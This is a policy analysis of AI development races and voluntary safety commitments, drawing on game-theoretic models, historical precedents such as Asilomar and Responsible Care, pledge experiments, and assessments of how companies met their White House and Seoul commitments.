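In the conflict zone, developers have a reason to sign even though those who stay out are never punished. PS developers play UNSAFE against anyone who hasn't promised, so an AU-out developer can never exploit them. This conditional commitment works better here than promising to be careful with everyone.

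Punishing only broken promises also has an advantage over punishing all UNSAFE behaviour. Han (2022) shows in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that blanket punishment also suppresses risk-taking where developers as a group would prefer it. If only broken promises are punished, developers can decline to promise when the risk is low, and no regulator has to measure the risk in advance. That would partly answer the Collingridge dilemma. But developers in the model learn which strategy works best by copying one another over many races. If the race to build very powerful AI happens only once, real developers will not be able to learn this way.

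### Does it help if rivals know more about each other?

The models seem to contradict each other about how much developers should know. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams would be better off not knowing how capable they and their rivals were. Askell and colleagues want companies to be more open about their beliefs, plans and actions, because otherwise they cannot trust each other. In Han and colleagues' model, broken promises can be punished only if developers notice them.

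Part of the disagreement disappears if luck helps decide who wins. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the best score always wins, so teams have reason to compete for even a tiny lead. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let a team with a lower score win sometimes. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was riskier than private information only when small leads were very likely to decide the race.

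Even in the original model, public information is safer than private information at e = 0.5, with a risk of 42% rather than 56%. Complete ignorance is always safer, but frontier developers have not been in that position for a long time, since anyone can compare the AI models they have released.

The effect of information also depends on what it is about. A company has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is just behind, and a reason to keep its promise if it learns that the rival has kept its own. Askell and colleagues mostly mean the second kind of information. They suggest that companies explain their release decisions, let outsiders visit and open individual systems to scrutiny, but they do not recommend publishing everything. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The two kinds of information are hard to separate when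 the promise is to slow down, because an inspector who can tell whether a company has slowed down can probably also tell how far it has got.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied such a promise over time in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face some risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

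The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger as a single hazard rate and compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In one example, g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard rate is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because each would gain by racing no matter what the other did. If it is above 1, unconditional racing is not an equilibrium but pacing is, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it.

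Between the cutoffs, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. With a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.340 if it lets a determined racer catch up and 0.345 if it races too. An early promise could be valuable even if no court or regulator enforces it, because each firm would then know which equilibrium to expect.

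The firms can sustain such a promise by threatening to race. Each keeps to the slower pace as long as both always have, but if either speeds up, both race from then on. This escape clause is useful because it removes the reward for cheating.

Pacing works only if firms notice cheating soon enough. Suppose a firm releases each model six months after building it, and rivals cannot see its progress until then. With g = 0.5, a firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of work at full speed, and keeps it even if its rival then starts racing. When the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking research inside the companies. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), concerns firms that can stop but never restart. If news of a stop travels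 too slowly for a rival to respond in time, endless racing becomes self-enforcing, and if trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

The two positions on information are compatible if they apply at different times, with ignorance making it easier to agree on a promise and openness later making it easier to keep.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also gives a reason to agree early that does not depend on ignorance. A leader will wait for safety research to catch up only if the research is not too far behind. If it is too far behind, waiting would mean a long period of lost growth while the existing system remained dangerous, so the leader prefers to carry on. If two companies put off an agreement until their models are far beyond what anyone can make safe, both may no longer want one.

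### Can a voluntary promise slow the race?

Fudenberg and Koh allow for voluntary pacing, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. Gan models three developers passing through a dangerous period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. In the main scenario, they devote half, get through the period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rule binding all three, set to maximise their combined payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

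Gan explains the difference by comparing how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, for a developer to accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. A racing developer requires about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that 0.083, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.005 from counting only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 0.075 from the advantage it hopes to gain over its rivals. Each developer would therefore want to speed up again if all were moving at the common rule's pace.

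If only one developer kept to that pace, its two rivals would cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. The world would still benefit greatly, but the careful developer would lose much of its chance of winning.

These figures depend heavily on the scenario. Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, and that choice accounts for much of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing developer demands about seven times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the common rule requires, down from 33 times.

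The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh comes mostly from what developers can do about a broken promise. Gan's developers each choose one research share for the entire period, so nobody can respond if a rival speeds up. The models differ on this more than on anything else:

| Model | Can developers see a breach? | What can follow a breach? | Is there a finish line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | No promises in the model | Nothing, since teams choose once | Yes, the first powerful AI |
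| Askell and colleagues | Yes, perfectly | Retaliation, if the game repeats | Not necessarily |
| Han and colleagues | Yes, by the next round | A rival or an institution slows the cheat | Yes, after W steps |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, at once or after a delay | The rival races too | No |
| Gan | No monitoring in the model | Nothing, since research shares are fixed | Yes, AI that surpasses human scientists |

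Gan's result is therefore a reasonable prediction for a pledge that nobody monitors. Real developers can partly monitor each other, because they see each other's products quickly but know much less about unreleased models. There are also more than two of them. In Gan's model, developers spend 11% of their computing power on research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. A threat to resume racing is also less targeted in a larger group, since carrying it out punishes everyone for what one company did.

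Most promises so far cover precautions and barely address speed. Gan also tested this kind of promise, by making every developer in the model spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%. The risk of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. It would have fallen further, but the developers responded to the lower danger by racing faster, raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. Gan expects the White House accord of 2026 to work in much the same way, making AI somewhat safer without slowing the race.

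None of these models lets a developer withdraw its promise, which may be the easiest way out of it. A developer that announces new terms before it speeds up has not cheated. In the scheme by Han and colleagues, it has moved from AS-in to AU-out, which nobody punishes. It does lose the restraint of rivals who are careful only with those who promise, but it loses nothing if those rivals were never careful.

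## How have early promises fared in other fields and in experiments?

Scientists and companies tried to agree on restraint long before frontier AI developers existed. Their attempts are a useful check on the models because real people could refuse to join, misunderstand one another or change the terms.

### Fission research, 1939–40

When physicists learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, Leo Szilard suspected that the split might release neutrons. Those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes writing to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February. He proposed that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately, and that nobody publish if uranium turned out to emit neutrons.

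The promise could hardly have come much earlier, since Szilard himself did not see the neutrons until 3 March. He and Edward Teller then wanted to keep the result secret. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to follow the majority. Within days they learned that Joliot's team had published its own results.

Szilard's group tried again that spring with the help of Niels Bohr. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but Joliot refused, apparently because the *Physical Review* had published a letter on the subject. The letter was sent in before all the Americans had joined, so it broke no promise, but Joliot may well have thought otherwise. Physicists kept publishing for about another year, although a few held papers back.

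Secrecy took hold only after war had begun in Europe. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication. The editors of the *Physical Review* withheld papers because they feared that German scientists could use them to build a bomb (APS News, 2024). The secrecy still came early enough to matter, because American physicists kept quiet about how well graphite slowed neutrons, while German researchers gave up on graphite after a discouraging measurement.

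The later attempt did better than the earlier one, partly because the danger was obvious by then and partly because it no longer needed every laboratory's consent. A few editors could block a paper even if its authors wanted to publish it. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they release their own models, so no one in an editor's position can block a release.

### The pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–75

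Biologists had more success. By 1974 they could join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and some worried about creating new diseases. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One kind would have made bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant, and the other involved animal tumour viruses, as Time's *Doomsday* explained.

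Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". The pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk.

This pause was easier to keep than most. It lasted seven months, ended with a meeting the signatories had called for, and left most research alone. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique, so some of the people most likely to win a race were asking for the pause. There was also little money at stake. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, which commercialized the technique, until 1976.

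That year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, turned the precautions into rules that laboratories had to follow to keep their grants. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval. The NIH also relaxed the rules as the experiments came to look safer, so scientists who found them too strict could hope to get them changed instead of breaking them.

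Frontier developers get their money from customers and from investors who want them to win, whereas the NIH, which funded the biologists, had no financial interest in which laboratory came first. Biologists also had to publish their work to get credit for it, which would have exposed any broken promise, while a developer can keep a new model to itself.

### Heritable genome editing, 2015–18

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington tried to set a norm for heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants would inherit. They declared it irresponsible to go ahead until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to its use. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies was more permissive, saying that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight.

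In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators said that he had raised the money himself and deliberately avoided supervision. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans but not made them public. Scientists around the world condemned him, but his punishment came from a court in Shenzhen, which sentenced him in December 2019 to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

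He had never promised anyone that he would wait, and his experiment required only a small team. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that few companies can do it, and they all know who the others are. In that respect a norm for AI should be easier to maintain. But a norm that nearly everyone follows can still be very useful in medicine, where a single breach harms a few patients. It is worth much less if a single breach could cause a global catastrophe.

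### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The closest precedent for AI companies' promises probably comes from the chemical industry. In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the entire industry's reputation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. By the late 1990s the association had about 180 members.

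King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe a programme with ten principles, six codes and more than 100 recommended practices, but no required level of pollution. Each company chose its own targets, and could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company also assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association that ran the programme called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

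To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the reports on toxic releases that American factories had to file with the government. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same part of the industry.

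Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This second result is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They found no sign in either analysis that joining made a company improve faster. Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report great progress that its promise had not caused.

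A membership that requires little of companies can attract those with the most to hide. This is worse than the problem with the Windfall Clause, whose signatories might merely expect never to pay.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to inspect one another. The Institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation limited the economic competition between them. It could also take its findings to the government regulator, which it did twice. In one case the regulator shut a plant down.

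The chemical industry later moved in the same direction. In 2002 it said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, later called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. But their data stop in 1996, so they cannot show whether the outside checks reduced pollution.

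AI safety frameworks have some of the same weaknesses, since developers mostly choose their own thresholds and assess their own compliance. There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so it should be easier to notice one that falls short. But King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' promises only because the law required every large factory to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined the program. A developer that breaks a promise might also take the lead in the whole industry, whereas a chemical company that did so saved some money on pollution control.

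### Do people keep pledges when they share a risk?

These cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why some promises held. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have run experiments on climate agreements, changing one condition at a time. AI companies have far more money at stake than the participants did, but the participants faced a similar choice between private gain and reducing a shared danger.

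In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 German students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips, and another €20 that she could lose but not spend. She could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost €15.

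The threshold was 150 chips on average, so cheap chips alone were never likely to be enough. Before buying any, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution of her own. The others saw her pledge, but it did not bind her. The only difference between the five versions of the game was how precisely the students knew the threshold:

| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
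| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

A simple calculation accounts for the sharp drop in the middle. Suppose the group is about to buy enough chips to be completely safe, and one student considers withholding a €1 chip. She would save €0.95, because the chip would have returned €0.05 to her. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, withholding one adds a one-in-ten chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50. If the range is 20 chips, the expected loss is only €0.75, and she gains by breaking her pledge. The saving equals the expected loss when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

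When students knew the threshold well, they mostly used pledges to show what they intended to give, but when they did not, they mostly used pledges to encourage others to give more.

This is bad news for promises about AI, since nobody knows to within 10% how capable a model can be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. An if-then commitment with a precise tripwire makes it clear when the promise applies, but a developer that expects the real danger to begin much later still has a reason to break it. Moreover, the players in the game bore the entire loss themselves, whereas an AI disaster would also harm the public.

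Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning partway through helps groups avoid a shared loss. They put 240 people in groups of six. Each person had $40 and could give up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's total fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned a narrower range, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132. Everyone could then make new pledges.

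Hurlstone and colleagues found that 90% of the groups that knew the threshold from the start gave at least $120, compared with 30% of those that never learned more. The vaguer warning raised the figure only to 40%, and the more precise one to 70%. With ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant, but contributions after the precise warning were significantly higher. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this would have cost each member just $22. A late agreement may therefore still be possible, but the evidence of danger would have to be very precise.

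### Does it help to review pledges?

Developers now publish their frameworks, and organisations such as METR compare them. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested something similar with 195 students in groups of five, roughly the number of leading American AI developers. Each student had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1. If a group gave 50 chips or fewer, every member was certain to lose €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily with each chip, reaching zero if the group gave all 100.

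The students set a group target, made individual pledges and contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions they also graded one another, much as teachers would, but the grades had no effect on anyone's money. Barrett (2015), in *Design of a Climate Agreement*, gives the average number of chips per group:

| When students graded one another | Target | Pledged | Given | Shortfall from pledges |
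| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 84.0 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 16.6 |
| After pledging | 95.2 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 25.8 |
| Between the two contributions | 88.2 | 83.6 | 63.6 | 20.0 |
| After both contributions | 96.7 | 91.5 | 69.0 | 22.5 |

Grading led people to promise more, but it had much less effect on what they gave, so the shortfall grew. In the best case, with grades at the very end, the average risk of the loss fell from 84% to 62%. That reduction would be valuable, but the increase in contributions was not statistically significant. Students also graded themselves higher than others graded them, which is a reason to be wary of companies' self-assessments.

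A group's success depended more on who was in it than on when its members graded one another. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage as a free rider. The eleven most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six least successful averaged more than one each. When the other members saw someone free riding, they cut their own contributions in the second stage. They were in effect using an escape clause, and doing so made the loss more likely for everyone.

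In a laboratory experiment, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, found that starting with something easy did not create more trust or improve cooperation. This weakens the case for using easy early promises to build trust for harder ones.

### What changes when there is a rival?

People generally take their promises seriously. Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, offered online workers a choice between $0.50 outright and $2 if they promised to return $1 later. Workers who kept the whole $2 faced no penalty. Among those who took the larger sum and understood the rules, 89% returned the dollar, compared with 11% of a group that had made no promise. When the sums were a tenth as large, 98% kept their promise.

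Explicit wording helped too. In another version with small sums, about 95% of workers paid the money back if they had promised to, compared with 74% if the experimenters had only asked them to. Other people guessed that 58% of the promisers would pay. If developers are similarly pessimistic about one another, they may turn down agreements that would have worked.

But these workers had no competitor, and keeping their word cost them at most a dollar. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of players who had made no promises raced each other and could move faster by taking risks. Players took more risks after their opponent had done so. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe option.

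Players who took a risk in the first round were more likely to take risks later. If developers behave the same way, their first actions in a race may matter as much as the promises they made before it.

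## How many of their published promises do AI companies keep?

AI companies have made many of their promises in public, so outsiders can check how many they keep. The easiest to compare are two lists that many companies signed in the same words, one for the White House in 2023 and the other in Seoul in 2024. By the end of 2024, the average signatory of the White House list could show that it had done about half of what it promised. The sixteen companies that first signed in Seoul all promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and ten have since published one.

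### The White House commitments

The companies promised the White House that they would:

- test their models for dangers such as helping to make biological weapons, using both staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who steals them can run it;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
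- mark audio and images that their AI has generated;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and on safety tests;
- research the risks that AI poses to society;
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company far enough behind OpenAI could sign it without promising anything about its next model. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

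In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken from the original wording. A company got a point for each item that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

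One item, for example, comes from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot developer, did so. OpenAI did not earn this point but had the highest score, with 25 of the 30 items, or 83%. Apple had the lowest, 13%, and the average was 52%.

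The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Each of the 16 companies could earn three points, one per item, and together they earned about eight of the possible 48. Eleven companies got none. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Some of the eleven hardly develop models and have few weights to protect, and others may have good security that they prefer not to describe. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two points, presumably without making their weights easier to steal, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

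The companies scored highest, about 92% on average, on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got full marks because they made no models that generate either. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing private information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

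Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. An earlier version of Wang and colleagues' paper, in which the overall average was a point higher, gave averages of 69% for the companies that signed in July 2023 and 45% for those that signed in September. This is weak evidence for making promises early, because the two groups signed only two months apart and both had more than 15 months to comply before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fit the first group's businesses better. That group included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the second included Adobe and Salesforce, which mostly sell other kinds of software. Inflection signed in the first round but scored only 37%.

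### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because they required each company to publish a document by a fixed date. The text (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) gave the signatories until the AI summit in France in February 2025 to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. They had to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, how they would stay below it, and what they would do if a model reached it. A company could change its approach later if it published its reasons. The text set no penalty for missing the deadline.

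The sixteen original signatories included the leading American developers and companies from Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks that companies have published. The list from March 2025 and METR's update that December put the original signatories in four groups:

| What the company had published | Companies |
| --- | --- |
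| A framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A draft in February 2025 and a full version in August | xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM summarised its existing rules, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Four more companies signed after the summit. Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic published frameworks, but the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax had not done so by December 2025.

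METR's list records only whether a framework exists. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that monitors AI companies' safety policies, also checked whether each framework contained everything the company had promised. Nine days after the deadline, it judged that ten of the sixteen companies had fallen short, including Meta, which had published a framework. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The watchdog considered the risk thresholds vague even in the better frameworks.

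xAI was late by its own account as well as by the summit's. Its draft of February 2025 ran to eight pages, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, and consisted largely of placeholders. The company set itself a new deadline of 10 May for the final version, and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July it released its new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the report on safety tests that developers usually publish with a new model. xAI (2025) finally issued its full *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August.

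In its new framework, xAI made an unusually precise promise to deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the framework made no exception for coding models, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

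Outsiders could identify this breach within days because xAI had promised a specific number and then published the result. If it had promised only to take honesty seriously, it could have released the same model without breaking its word. Companies therefore have a reason to make vague promises, especially if critics punish a broken promise more than a weak one.

### When is a safety report late?

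Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". Google published no model card, its name for a system card, with the release. In 2023 it had promised the White House a report, including safety test results, on every major public release more powerful than existing models. It had made similar promises in Seoul and under a G7 code of conduct.

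Asked about the missing model card, Google DeepMind told Nolan and Kahn (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the card would come with the full launch. Yet Google had just made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The first model card appeared 22 days after the release, according to TIME, and had only a brief section on safety. Google published detailed results on 28 April, 34 days after the release.

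In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". In the letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, they also asked the company to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Google DeepMind told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*) that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute. But it told TIME that it had given the institute the model in question only after releasing it.

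The White House and Seoul texts both require companies to publish reports but don't say how soon after a release, so Google could argue that it kept its promise by publishing late. That reading makes the promise much less useful, since a safety report helps people most before they start relying on the model. The parliamentarians had a stronger case that Google had broken its promise on outside testing. The Seoul signatories promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google DeepMind did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether government institutes had tested the model, and its updated card mentioned outside testers without naming them. The company named several only when TIME asked in August.

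Google was not the only company with gaps in its safety reporting. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. It published no report for GPT-4.1, saying this was "not a frontier model" because some other OpenAI models did better on many tests. That defence may well be correct, since the Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Meta published a report with Llama 4, but safety researchers criticised it as short and lacking in detail.

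A similar dispute arose in February 2026, this time over what counts as a new model. Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said its further tests had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, which seems plausible but is not certain.

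The late reports are a small test of whether companies keep a promise when doing so would delay a product. If OpenAI had held back Deep Research for about three weeks, and Google had held back Gemini 2.5 Pro for about five, their safety reports would have been on time by any reasonable interpretation. Both released the product first. The delays might have been even shorter, because both companies said they had already done safety testing and so mainly had to write it up. If they were unwilling to accept a delay of a few weeks, it's hard to be confident that they would accept one of several months.

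### The AI Safety Index

Both lists of promises are now several years old, and companies have made and changed many others since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. They also sent each company a survey, which five completed.

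Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a grade from A to F in the areas they knew best. They judged the companies against absolute standards, not against each other, and each expert decided how much weight to give each heading. The institute averaged their grades within each of six areas, and then averaged the six to get an overall grade. No company got more than a C+:

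| Company | White House items met by end of 2024 | Seoul framework by June 2026 | Index grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C |
| Google | 77% | Published | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Did not sign | Not published | D- |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | Did not sign | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published late | F |
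| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | F |

OpenAI's 83% and its C are compatible, because Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had done what they promised, while the institute's experts assessed whether they were doing enough. A company that promised very little could keep every promise and still fail by the institute's standard. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke none of them.

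Z.ai and Mistral did sign, but still had no framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. Z.ai's chief executive has signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. None of the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind has gone that far. But the statement doesn't commit Z.ai to anything in the meantime, whereas outsiders could have checked its models against a framework.

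The experts were most worried about promises to pause if a company's models came close to a danger threshold. They thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these promises. Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with one to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI's revised framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival behaved differently, and Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

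Some of these changes let a company out of its commitments depending on what its rivals do, and the other companies can already point to xAI's weaker practice.

Mistral, one of the companies with failing grades, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights for anyone to use (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair point about some of the headings. One, for instance, covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once they have the weights. But it does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since Meta published one when it too was releasing its weights.

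### What can a score not show?

All these scores depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything a company did in private, although only one of the eight White House promises was a promise to publish. A company that had excellent security but never discussed it publicly would therefore score zero on protecting its model weights. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, so its scores could be too high for companies that say a lot. For example, its evidence that Anthropic has put most of its safety framework into practice is Anthropic's own answer to the survey.

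Even an accurate score doesn't measure how much a promise changed what a company did. The chemical companies in Responsible Care cut their toxic emissions substantially, but so did companies that had promised nothing. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so their study has no such comparison. They could have made one by applying the same 30 items to xAI and Mistral, which had not signed, or by scoring each signatory's conduct just before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they have done to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate, but outsiders could check some of their claims.

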